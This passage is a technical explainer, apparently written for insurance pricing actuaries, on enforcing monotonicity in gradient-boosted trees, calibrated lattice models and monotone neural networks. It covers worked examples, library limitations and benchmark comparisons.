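CatBoost, the third major library, grows symmetric trees by default, in which every group at a given level splits on the same condition (CatBoost, *Common parameters*). The tree in the worked example has this form. Each leaf on the better side has one counterpart on the worse side that differs only in bonus-malus, so an algorithm can compare the two directly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares the three libraries on credit data and finds that the constraints reduced accuracy only slightly on large datasets. Koklev writes that CatBoost adjusts the leaf values at every iteration to keep the model monotone. XGBoost and LightGBM mainly restrict splits and bound leaves.

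| | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Rejects splits and sets midpoint bounds | The same by default, with two looser kinds of bound as options | Adjusts leaf values in symmetric trees |
| Missing values, by default | Go to whichever side gives the larger gain, at each split | Get special handling, which the user can switch off | Count as lower than every other value |
| Main restrictions | Trees may be too shallow with histogram splitting | No constraint on categories, and an incomplete one with linear leaves | Numerical factors only, and no training on graphics chips |

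The restrictions matter most when an insurer changes its software or hardware. CatBoost lists monotonicity constraints among its *Known limitations* for Spark, a system that spreads calculations over many computers, so a team that moves its training there loses them. LightGBM lets the user replace the constant in each leaf with a small linear formula. It then enforces the constraint when it chooses splits but not when it fits the formulas, so the prediction can move in the wrong direction within a leaf, and the constraint is no longer hard.

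H2O, another machine learning platform, supports monotonicity constraints only for certain distributions. Its documentation page *monotone_constraints* lists the Gaussian, Bernoulli and Tweedie distributions, plus the quantile distribution for H2O's own GBM. It omits the Poisson and gamma distributions, which actuaries commonly use for claim frequency and severity. An insurer could instead model total loss directly with the Tweedie distribution, which allows for many policies with no loss and a range of positive amounts for the rest.

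### Limits of the method

Histogram splitting is a common way to speed up training. The algorithm groups the values of each factor into bins, up to 255 by default in LightGBM, and considers only the cut-offs between bins. Rejecting the cut-offs that would violate the constraint may leave a group of policies with no candidates, and that branch then stops growing. The trees may be "unnecessarily shallow" as a result, according to the XGBoost documentation, which suggests using more bins. This helps for a factor with many values, such as population density, but the Belgian bonus-malus scale, with levels 0 to 22, has at most 22 cut-offs however many bins the user allows.

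When a constrained factor loses splits, other factors gain them. *Monotonic*, a tutorial for Google's decision forest library YDF, trains two GBMs on census records similar to those above, one with increasing constraints on age and hours worked. These two inputs account for 1,389 of 4,324 splits in the unconstrained model and 667 of 4,518 in the constrained one. Splits on the survey weight, the number of people a record represents, rise from 920 to 1,283. The survey weight has no obvious connection to income, so some of the noise that the constraints removed from age and hours may have moved there. This is one training run, but the same could happen in pricing. An actuary who constrains bonus-malus should recheck the curves for the unconstrained factors.

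Monotonicity also requires an order. Vehicle brand has no natural order, and LightGBM and CatBoost do not accept constraints on categorical factors. When categories do have an order, such as low, medium and high annual mileage, the modeller can number them 1, 2 and 3 and constrain the numbered factor. But software that numbers them alphabetically will put high first, low second and medium third, and the constraint will then enforce a meaningless order.

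Missing values also have no position in the order. At each split, XGBoost tries sending all policies with a missing value left and then right, and keeps the direction with the larger gain. A driver with no recorded bonus-malus level may therefore be grouped with the good risks in one tree and the bad risks in the next. The constraint orders the two sides as wholes, including these drivers, but does not determine how much a driver with an unknown level should pay compared with one whose level is known.

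CatBoost by default treats a missing value as lower than all others, which does not always give sensible predictions under a monotonicity constraint. If predicted frequency must never fall as the bonus-malus level increases, a driver with no recorded level can never have a higher predicted frequency than an identical driver with the best level. For the deductible, where the constraint runs the other way, a missing value gets the highest predicted cost. The user can choose to treat missing values as the highest instead.

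Zeros can cause a similar problem. Some data formats save space by not storing them, and Chen and Guestrin's algorithm treats unstored entries as missing. On the Belgian scale, 0 is the best level. In a small group with unlucky claims, the algorithm could send the drivers at level 0 to the worse side of a split while those at level 1 stay on the better side. The best drivers would then get a higher prediction than the next best, even though the two sides are in the right order.

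## Calibrators and lattices

Researchers at Google combined calibrators and lattices into monotone models. These models learn during training where to place a driver whose bonus-malus level is unknown, whereas a tree has no natural place for that driver. To enforce monotonicity, a tree-growing algorithm restricts splits, while a lattice model stores its outputs at fixed points and keeps those outputs in order.

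### Calibrators

A calibrator is a curve for a single input, made of straight segments. The modeller fixes the points where the segments meet, known as keypoints, and training sets the height of the curve at each one. For an input $x$ between keypoints $a_k$ and $a_{k+1}$ with heights $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$, the output is

$$c(x) = b_k + \frac{x - a_k}{a_{k+1} - a_k}\,(b_{k+1} - b_k).$$

Suppose the keypoints for the Belgian bonus-malus scale are 0, 5, 10 and 22, and training gives them heights of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Level 8 is three-fifths of the way from 5 to 10, so its output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The curve never falls if each height is at least as large as the one before, which takes three inequalities here.

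The same curve can be written as a sum of neural network units that replace negative values with zero, but monotonicity is much simpler to enforce on the heights (You, Ding and colleagues, *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, 2017). *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) places the keypoints so that each segment covers about the same number of training examples. Extra keypoints normally make it easier to fit noise. The risk is small in a monotone curve, according to Unofficial Google Data Science's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020), because the curve can rise faster or slower but cannot wiggle.

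A categorical factor such as vehicle brand gets one learned number per category. If the modeller knows that low mileage should cost no more than medium, and medium no more than high, two inequalities on the numbers for those categories enforce this, regardless of the labels' alphabetical order. A missing value can have its own learned number, and further inequalities can keep the prediction for a driver with an unknown bonus-malus level between those for the best and worst levels.

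### A lattice with two inputs

A lattice is a grid of learned values, and the model interpolates between them. The smallest lattice for two factors has four values, one for each corner of a square. In the example below, the numbers are invented, and each value is a score that a log link turns into a claim frequency. Calibrators have already rescaled both factors to run from 0 to 1.

| | New vehicle ($v=0$) | Old vehicle ($v=1$) |
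|---|---|---|
| Best bonus-malus ($u=0$) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Worst bonus-malus ($u=1$) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With $\theta_{uv}$ as the value at corner $(u,v)$, the score for any policy is

$$f(u,v) = (1-u)(1-v)\,\theta_{00} + (1-u)\,v\,\theta_{01} + u\,(1-v)\,\theta_{10} + u\,v\,\theta_{11}.$$

The four weights add up to 1, and the nearest corner gets the most weight. A driver at bonus-malus level 8 ($u = 0.58$) whose vehicle is a quarter of the way along its scale ($v = 0.25$) has a score of 0.315 × 0.2 + 0.105 × 0.5 + 0.435 × 0.4 + 0.145 × 0.3, or about 0.33.

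The score changes gradually with each factor, without the steps of a GBM. When Gupta and colleagues scored how well advertisements matched searches, they found that the steps of a boosted model made scores fluctuate for cases close to a cut-off. In insurance, the same steps would make a premium jump when a customer's characteristics barely change.

To see how the score responds to bonus-malus, take the derivative with respect to $u$:

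$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u} = (1-v)(\theta_{10} - \theta_{00}) + v\,(\theta_{11} - \theta_{01}).$$

This derivative is a weighted average of two differences, one down each column of the table. If neither column falls, the average cannot be negative, whatever the vehicle's age. In the example, the first column rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.2, so the derivative is 0.2 − 0.4$v$. A worse bonus-malus level therefore lowers the price for any vehicle more than halfway along the age scale.

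The same argument holds with more inputs, although there are more columns to average, and it applies to each cell of a larger grid. The calibrator preserves the result because feeding an increasing curve into an increasing surface gives an increasing function, so the ordering is a hard constraint.

The lattice constraint is also no stricter than necessary. The derivative equals the first difference at $v = 0$ and the second at $v = 1$, so such a surface can be monotone only if both columns are in order. The constraint on boosted trees, by contrast, excludes some monotone models.

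### Training: a step, then a projection

Training alternates between a gradient step and a projection. The gradient step moves the grid values and calibrator heights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of policies, which may put some values or heights in the wrong order. The projection then adjusts them to satisfy every inequality while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

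Suppose a gradient step produces the four values in the table, and only bonus-malus has a constraint. The first column already rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so it stays as it is. The second falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the projection moves both values to their average, 0.4. The squared changes add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Lowering only the 0.5 to 0.3 would make the sum 0.04.

| | New vehicle | Old vehicle |
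|---|---|---|
| Best bonus-malus | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst bonus-malus | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The projection gives both corners equal weight, even if one represents far more policies than the other. Later gradient steps move the values again and correct for this. For the lattice alone, with a Poisson error and a log link, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Training the calibrators at the same time makes the problem non-convex. Gupta and colleagues started every run from the same sensible initial values and found that accuracy sometimes depended heavily on the size of the gradient steps. An insurer that retrains with different settings may therefore get different curves, as with an ordinary neural network.

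Projection becomes harder when a value belongs to several pairs, because repairing one pair can break another. Google's TensorFlow Lattice, a library of calibrators and lattices for the machine learning framework TensorFlow, handles this with an algorithm named after the statistician Richard Dykstra. (Gupta and colleagues had used a faster approximation.) The library divides the inequalities into groups of pairs that have no value in common. Taking one group at a time, it

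1. undoes the change it made the last time it handled that group,
2. averages every pair that is in the wrong order, and
3. stores the new change.

Undoing the old change matters because a later repair may have made it unnecessary. One pass covers all the groups.

Suppose a column has three grid points whose values must not decrease from one to the next, and a gradient step leaves them at 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The nearest column that satisfies this constraint is 0.3, 0.3, 0.3.

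| | Best | Middle | Worst | Largest reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| After pass 1 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| After pass 2 | 0.338 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.056 |
| After pass 3 | 0.309 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.014 |

### What ten passes guarantee

From the second pass on, each pass shrinks the reversal in this column to a quarter of its size, but it never reaches zero. According to TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_lib.project_by_dykstra* documentation, the projection is exact only after infinitely many passes, and any finite number may leave a small violation. The lattice layer makes ten passes by default, which here would leave a reversal of less than one millionth, too small to change a premium by a cent. But a grid with several constrained factors may converge more slowly, and a model with even a tiny reversal is still not monotone.

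After the ten passes, the library therefore adjusts the values until they fully satisfy the inequalities. The result is in the right order but not exactly the nearest such grid, according to the page for TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_lib.finalize_constraints*. By default this happens after every gradient step, so the constraint is hard throughout training and the small number of passes only makes the fit somewhat less precise. A user can switch this adjustment off to help training converge, but must then apply it once at the end, or the finished model may contain small reversals. The layer also has a function that checks whether the values satisfy the constraints within a tolerance the user chooses.

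This extra step does not cover every shape that the library offers. One option makes one factor's effect stronger than another's, which resembles the pairwise monotonicity of Chen and Ye and would suit a pair such as recent and older claims. The page for TensorFlow's *tfl.layers.Lattice* warns that the finished model might not strictly satisfy this constraint and advises more passes. Another option requires a valley, where the prediction falls up to the middle grid point and rises after it. This suits driver age well, and the calibrator can learn the age at which the prediction is lowest. But the extra step has no setting for valleys either, so an insurer that promises such a shape in a rate filing should check the finished grid.

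### More inputs, and ways to keep the grid small

A grid with two points for each of its $D$ inputs needs a value for every combination of low and high, or $2^D$ values in total. The nine factors in the French motor data need 512. Constraints on three of them (bonus-malus, density and power) add 3 × 2⁸ = 768 inequalities. Twenty factors need about a million values, which Gupta and colleagues regard as roughly the practical limit, and thirty need over a billion.

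Good calibrators help keep the grid coarse. In the advertising application, a lattice without them needed four grid points for each of five inputs, or 1,024 values. With calibrators, two points per input were enough, and the whole model had 57 parameters. Its accuracy was 78.7%, against 78.4% for the larger model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Fard, Canini and colleagues, 2016) handles larger numbers of inputs by adding up many small lattices, each using only a few factors. Fifty lattices with five inputs each have 50 × 32 = 1,600 values in total. The sum is monotone for the same reason that a sum of monotone trees is. However, two factors can interact only if they appear in the same lattice. One method assigns factors to lattices at random. Another, Crystals, estimates how strongly each pair of factors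 interacts and then puts the pairs with the strongest interactions in the same lattices. Fard and colleagues report that their models are smaller and faster than random forests, which average many independently grown trees, with similar or better accuracy. *Monotonic Kronecker-Factored Lattice* (Morioka, Louidor Ilan and Bakst, 2021) replaces the grid with a sum of products of one-input curves, so storage grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

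Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced, stack three kinds of layer. Calibrators reshape each input. Linear layers form weighted sums of the inputs, so training determines which factors are combined. Small lattices then model the interactions. In a linear layer, the weights on constrained factors must not be negative, so the algorithm sets any negative ones to zero after each gradient step. If at least one input to a lattice carries a monotonicity constraint, the next layer treats the lattice's output as constrained too. A rise in bonus-malus therefore cannot lower the output of any later layer.

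The layers between the lattices are essential. Seungil You and colleagues proved that without them, stacked lattices that use the interpolation formula above and no input twice can represent only functions that one large lattice could also represent.

Depth brought modest gains in the four tasks they tested. In the table, the ensemble is a set of small lattices arranged by Crystals. The last row shows mean squared error, for which lower is better.

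| Task | Ensemble: parameters | Ensemble: test result | Deep network: parameters | Deep network: test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify what a user wants | 15,840 | 72.01% | 27,903 | 72.48% |
| Predict income above 50,000 dollars | 3,360 | 85.87% | 40,549 | 86.08% |
| Judge whether a result is useful | 9,920 | 65.13% | 81,051 | 65.26% |
| Predict a human rater's score | 1,980 | 1.2109 | 81,601 | 1.2096 |

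On the income data, the deep network classified about 34 more people correctly out of 16,281, but used twelve times as many parameters. All the models in these experiments were monotone, so the results do not show how the constraint affects accuracy.

### The case studies of 2015

Gupta and colleagues compared monotone lattices with unconstrained models on problems from Google's products. For three of the five case studies, they report plain accuracy on held-out examples.

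| Task | Training examples | Inputs (constrained) | Linear model | Random forest | Monotone lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same business? | 8,000 | 9 (7) | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Does an advertisement match a search? | 235,996 | 5 (5) | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Should a web page display an element? | 20,000 | 16 (15) | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

In the business task, removing the constraints lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%, a difference of about 20 of the 4,000 test pairs, which Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant. They attribute the benefit to the small training set of 3,000 examples, where the constraints kept the model from fitting noise. The treatment of missing data had a larger effect. Accuracy was 81.9% when missing values had their own points in the grid and 80.7% when the model learned a single number to replace them for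 each factor.

The fourth case study combined two sets of predictions about user categories and used no monotonicity constraints. Compared with using one set alone, the lattice improved accuracy by 9.7 percentage points and a random forest improved it by 9.3.

The fifth has the clearest parallel with insurance. Gupta and colleagues trained a lattice with 531,441 values on 400 million pairs of YouTube videos to predict which video a user would rather watch next. The constrained model was about half a percentage point less accurate than the unconstrained one on held-out clicks, but it did better on measures of user engagement in live tests. Users can click only on videos that the existing system has already ranked highly, so the data covered other videos poorly, and the unconstrained model distorted its predictions for them to fit the popular ones better. An insurer likewise has claims only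 for the customers it accepted, so a test on past policies would not reveal a similar distortion. Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the live tests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

These results are more than a decade old. Random forests were the main competitor, and none of the comparisons included a modern boosting library or used insurance claims. Lattices are no longer the usual benchmark in research on monotone networks. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) lists three other designs, SMM, LMN and MonoKAN, as the strongest. Some researchers still build on lattices, for example in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025).

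### The software in 2026

TensorFlow Lattice still works, but its development has nearly stopped. The latest release listed on Safety's *Tensorflow-lattice* page is version 2.1.1, from 30 July 2024, and as of October 2025 the package index Ecosyste.ms showed no later change to the code. One of the library's tutorials shows output from March 2026, so at least that example still ran then.

In the same month, Google announced that it would limit work on TensorFlow to bug and security fixes, dependency updates, and reviews of outside contributions. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) lists ten related projects covered by this commitment, and Lattice is not among them. A small project provides a version of Lattice for PyTorch, a rival framework. RepositoryStats' *willbakst/pytorch-lattice* page showed 30 stars and no code changes for ten months.

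This is a drawback for an insurer, which may have to refit a filed model for years. It matters less for calculating premiums, because a trained lattice consists of keypoints, heights and grid values, and a programmer can use these in the two formulas above to reproduce its predictions without the library.

### How much of the model a person can read

According to the TensorFlow Lattice overview, each part of a model is easy to analyse and understand because each layer's parameters are its outputs. This is true of a small model. An actuary can plot every calibrator, and each number in the grid above is the score for a driver the actuary can describe in words.

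The calibrator plot shows where on the scale the price changes fastest, but the actuary needs the grid to find out by how much. Between bonus-malus levels 5 and 10, the example curve rises from 0.4 to 0.7. In the projected grid, this raises the score for a new vehicle by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which increases its predicted claim frequency by about 6%, and leaves the score for an old vehicle unchanged.

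Gupta and colleagues simplify the grid with a torsion penalty, which discourages differences between parallel edges, here between the rise in the first column and the rise in the second. If the two rises are equal, the score is a sum of one term for each factor, and the log link turns it into a product of multipliers, as in a GLM, the standard pricing model. A stronger penalty therefore moves the lattice closer to a GLM and leaves less room for interactions.

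Lattice models quickly become harder to read as they grow. A single lattice for the nine French factors has 512 values, each with a clear meaning but too many to take in together. In an ensemble of fifty five-input lattices for 30 factors, each factor appears in about eight lattices on average, and its effect is the sum of its effects in all of them. In a deep lattice network, the inputs to the later lattices are weighted mixtures of many factors, so a grid corner no longer corresponds to a type of driver. The actuary can still plot individual curves, and those for constrained factors will all go the right way, but the network as a whole is opaque. Laub, Pho and Wong's Actuarial Neural Additive Model avoids this by using lattices only for single factors and pairs.

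## Neural networks that are monotone by construction

A lattice is monotone because training keeps its grid values in order. An ordinary neural network has no grid, but it is monotone if none of its weights are negative and every unit's activation function, which the unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, never decreases. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace this method to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang.

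If $h^{(0)}$ is the list of rating factors and $\sigma$ the activation function, each layer computes

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad W^{(\ell)} \ge 0.$$

If two policies differ in only one factor, every output of the first layer is at least as high for the policy with the higher value. Multiplying by non-negative weights and summing cannot reverse their order, nor can adding the same constant $b$ to both or applying $\sigma$, which never decreases. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the final score. As with boosted trees, the exponential at the end preserves the order.

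Training can keep the weights non-negative without a projection step. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which proves monotonicity layer by layer, trains an unrestricted number and uses its square as the weight. Other networks use the absolute value or the exponential instead. Any values of the unrestricted numbers give a monotone network, so the guarantee still holds after a refit on next year's claims.

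### Constraining only some factors

An insurer wants the price to rise with the bonus-malus level but not necessarily with driver age. Runje and Shankaranarayana give each factor an indicator: 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing and 0 for no constraint. Each first-layer weight $w$ on the factor is then replaced by $|w|$, replaced by $-|w|$ or left unchanged, respectively. All weights in later layers must be non-negative. A higher bonus-malus level therefore never lowers the output of any first-layer unit, and later layers cannot reverse that. Age can push some first-layer units up and others down, so the price can rise or fall with age. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) credits Lang (2005) with proving this for networks with one hidden layer.

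In Richman and Wüthrich's network, which has layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, constraining bonus-malus, population density and vehicle power would fix the signs of 3 × 32 = 96 weights in the first layer and of all 648 weights after it. The effect of age also passes through those later weights, so the constraint limits the shape of the age curve too. Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore offer a second layout, in which the unconstrained factors first pass through their own unrestricted network, whose outputs are then combined with the constrained factors.

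### Why ReLU makes the curve convex

Most modern networks use the activation function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With non-negative weights, ReLU makes the whole network convex, meaning that as a factor increases, the curve can get steeper but never flatten. This is because adding convex curves with non-negative weights gives a convex curve, and so does applying ReLU to a convex curve.

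Suppose a factor has three evenly spaced values, and the scores should be 0, 0.10 and 0.12. The effect rises and then levels off, much like the Belgian GLM's multipliers of 1.00, 1.15 and 1.17 for the first three bonus-malus levels. On a convex curve, the middle value cannot exceed the average of the outer two, which is 0.06 here. The convex curve with the smallest squared error is a straight line:

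| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 0 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| Best convex fit | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.133 |

The middle group would pay about 2.6% too little and the other two about 1.3% too much. The exponential at the end does not help because it is also convex, and adding units does not help either. When Runje and Shankaranarayana fitted a cubic curve, which flattens before it steepens, a network with 32 units did hardly better than one with two. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) note in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* that a network of this kind, however large, misses the square root function by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1.

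The defect also affects unconstrained factors, unless they have their own network. In the Belgian data, claim frequency levels off after age 35 and starts to fall again around 50. A convex curve cannot follow this pattern, because its slope can never decrease.

### Bounded activations and what the theorems promise

Older networks avoided the defect with activations that level off on both sides, such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. In 2010 Daniels and Velikova proved that a network with non-negative weights, either of these activations, and as many hidden layers as inputs can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range as closely as desired.

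An argument from Mikulincer and Reichman shows that one hidden layer is not enough, even for two factors. Suppose the score should be 1 when both factors are at 1, but 0 when both are at 0 or when one is at 2 and the other at 0. A threshold unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ switches on when its weighted sum reaches some cut-off. If it is on at (1, 1), then $w_1 + w_2$ reaches the cut-off, and so does the larger of $2w_1$ and $2w_2$, so the unit is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). Any unit that raises the score at (1, 1) therefore raises it at one of those two points as well, and the score cannot be 0 at both.

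Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers, counting the final weighted sum, are always enough with threshold activations, however many inputs there are. For $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, a function whose slope never exceeds $L$ and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, they need at most

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

units. With $L = 1$ and an error of 0.1 in the score, or about 10% of the premium, the formula gives some 26,000 units for three factors and 39 million for five. Real claim curves may need far fewer, since this is only an upper limit. But Mikulincer and Reichman also construct a monotone function that a moderately sized unrestricted network can approximate, while a monotone threshold network needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The function comes from the theory of logical circuits, and there is no particular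 reason to expect claim costs to resemble it.

The theorems also give no method for finding the right weights. A threshold has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so gradient training cannot adjust the weights that feed into it. Sigmoids have a milder version of the problem, which non-negative weights make worse. If a unit adds up 32 inputs averaging 0.5, with weights averaging 0.5, the sum is about 8. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.0003, so training hardly changes the weights. In an ordinary network, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, which keeps the sum near zero. A modeller can choose the starting constants to offset this, but the result is sensitive to that choice.

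### Maxima and minima

Sill proposed a different structure in 1997. A min-max network calculates many weighted sums with sign-constrained weights, arranges them in groups, takes the maximum in each group and then the minimum of those maxima:

$$f(\boldsymbol{x}) = \min_{j}\, \max_{k}\, \left(\boldsymbol{w}_{jk} \cdot \boldsymbol{x} + b_{jk}\right).$$

Each weighted sum is monotone in the constrained factors, and taking a maximum or minimum cannot reverse an order, so $f$ is monotone too. The maximum produces the convex parts of the curve, and the minimum produces the parts that level off. With $u$ = 0, 1 and 2 for the three values of the factor, $\min(0.10u,\ 0.08 + 0.02u)$ gives exactly 0, 0.10 and 0.12. Sill proved that such networks can approximate any monotone function on a bounded range.

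They train badly, however. For any one policy, a single weighted sum determines the output, so only its weights receive a correction. A weighted sum that never determines the output for any policy stays as it started. Igel (2024), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth, strictly increasing versions. A standard smooth maximum is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_k e^{\beta a_k},$$

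which approaches the true maximum as $\beta$ grows. Every $a_k$ now influences the result a little, so every weight receives some correction. The network remains monotone and keeps its ability to approximate any monotone function.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) builds on the idea by adding a small network with non-negative weights after each maximum. The paper uses the resulting network to certify the safety of simulated systems, such as a power grid with 13,659 variables, but not to predict costs from noisy data.

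### Activations that bend the other way

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU and add two activations derived from it:

$$\sigma_1(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \sigma_2(z) = \min(0, z), \qquad \sigma_3(z) = \max(-1, \min(1, z)).$$

All three never decrease, so the earlier proof still applies. ReLU makes a curve steeper as the factor increases, $\sigma_2$ makes it flatter, and $\sigma_3$ levels off at both ends. With one ReLU unit and one $\sigma_2$ unit, the formula

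$$0.08 + 0.08\,\min(0, u - 1) + 0.02\,\max(0, u)$$

gives 0, 0.10 and 0.12, and neither weight is negative.

Runje and Shankaranarayana proved that a network with all three activations can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range. It has no more parameters than an unrestricted network of the same shape and trains in the usual way. The modeller must decide beforehand how many units in each layer get each activation. An actuary who is confident that an effect levels off can force it to do so by using only $\sigma_2$ throughout. Otherwise, the choice is one more setting to tune.

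Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that $\sigma_3$ is unnecessary. What matters is that successive layers level off on alternating sides, for example ReLU, then $\sigma_2$, then ReLU again. Combining the two produces a step:

$$\max\left(0,\ \min(0,\ \alpha z - \tfrac{1}{2}) + 1\right)$$

climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of $1/\alpha$, so a large $\alpha$ gives something close to a threshold. Sartor and colleagues proved that three hidden layers of this kind can pass exactly through any set of points that is itself in monotone order.

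Their proof builds the network layer by layer, with the points sorted by score. Units in the first layer draw boundaries between pairs of points. Each unit in the second layer combines some of these boundaries to mark out a region that contains a given point but none that should score higher. Each unit in the third layer is on for exactly the points that should score at least as much as its own point. The last layer adds up the increases in score. For the three scores above, it adds 0.10 from the middle value on and another 0.02 at the high value. Since every increase is positive, no weight has to be negative.

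They also removed the sign restriction on the weights. A layer splits its weight matrix into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$ and computes

$$W^{+}\sigma(\boldsymbol{h}) + W^{-}\sigma(-\boldsymbol{h}) + \boldsymbol{b}.$$

With ReLU, a weight of 0.02 contributes $0.02\max(0, h)$, and a weight of −0.08 contributes $-0.08\max(0,-h)$, which equals $0.08\min(0,h)$. Neither term decreases as $h$ increases. The size of the weight sets the slope and its sign determines which side is flat, so training makes the choice that Runje and Shankaranarayana leave to the modeller. Sartor and colleagues used standard starting weights without special tuning.

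### A bounded slope plus a straight line

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start from a network $g$ whose weights can have any sign but whose slope with respect to each factor always lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. For every factor in the set $S$ that should be monotone, they add a straight line with slope $\lambda$:

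$$f(\boldsymbol{x}) = g(\boldsymbol{x}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad 0 \le \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \le 2\lambda \quad \text{for } i \in S.$$

The line rises at least as fast as $g$ can fall, so their sum never decreases. Training enforces the bound on $g$ by limiting the total size of the weights in each layer, with the product of these limits at most $\lambda$.

For the three scores, the steepest slope is 0.10, so $\lambda$ must be at least 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.05$, $g$ is 0, 0.05 and 0.02, and the line adds 0, 0.05 and 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.03$, the score could rise by at most 0.06 per step, so the network could not reproduce the jump to the middle value.

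The bound can also help an insurer answer the NAIC's question about whether a small change in one characteristic causes a large change in premium. With $\lambda = 0.05$, raising a constrained factor by one unit multiplies the predicted frequency by at most $e^{0.10}$, or 1.105. For an unconstrained factor, the limit is about 5% in either direction. The networks above do not set such a limit in advance. If the true effect is steeper than the limit, the model will understate it unless the modeller raises $\lambda$ or rescales the factor.

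ReLU works poorly here. Where a factor has no effect, $g$ must fall at exactly the maximum rate to cancel the line, but ReLU is flat over half its range and weakens slopes from layer to layer. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams instead sort the values within small groups of units, which preserves slopes (*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, 2023). With one way of limiting the weights, such networks can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay within the bound. Nolte and colleagues had no proof of this for the version that trained best, although they found no function it could not fit. An experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses their network to decide in real time which particle collisions to record.

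### Integrating a positive function

A function whose slope is always positive must increase. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore let a network predict the slope and integrate it. For one constrained factor $x$ and the other factors $\boldsymbol{z}$,

$$F(x, \boldsymbol{z}) = \int_0^x f(t, \boldsymbol{z})\, dt + \beta(\boldsymbol{z}), \qquad f > 0.$$

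The networks $f$ and $\beta$ can have any structure, as long as the output of $f$ is positive. For the three scores, $f$ must average 0.10 over the first interval and 0.02 over the second. Wehenkel and Louppe sketch a proof that this form can approximate every continuously differentiable monotone function of $x$.

This guarantee holds for the exact integral. In practice, the computer approximates the integral with a weighted sum of $f$ at a limited number of points between 0 and $x$. These points move as $x$ increases, so the calculated score could dip slightly if $f$ changes sharply and the points are few. An insurer that files such a model should check the calculated scores for such dips.

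The formula also makes the score monotone in only one factor. An insurer could add separate integrals for bonus-malus, density and power, with the unconstrained factors in $\boldsymbol{z}$, but then the constrained factors could not interact with each other. Wehenkel and Louppe designed and tested the method for estimating probability distributions, which needs only one increasing variable at a time.

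### Benchmarks, none of them on insurance claims

Sartor and colleagues compared nine methods on five public datasets. The table shows seven of the methods. The tasks are to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default, how many comments a blog post will receive, a car's fuel economy and whether a patient has heart disease. For the blog and fuel tasks, lower scores are better.

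| Model | Reoffending | Loan default | Blog (error) | Fuel (error) | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | 0.176 | – | – |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 | 13.34 | 86% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 0.163 | 10.14 | 75% |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 | 10.31 | 89% |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 0.154 | 8.37 | 89% |
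| Bounded slope plus line | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.160 | 7.58 | 90% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 | 7.34 | 94% |

On the first three tasks, the old method with sigmoids comes close to the best result. Its gap of 0.2 percentage points on reoffending is about 12 of the 6,172 people in the dataset. The differences are larger for fuel economy and heart disease, but the fuel dataset has only 398 cars, and the sigmoid network's error there varied by 1.86 between runs. The min-max network's poor results on heart disease fit its reputation for getting stuck in training. Igel's smooth version reached 91.3% in the 2026 comparison in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*.

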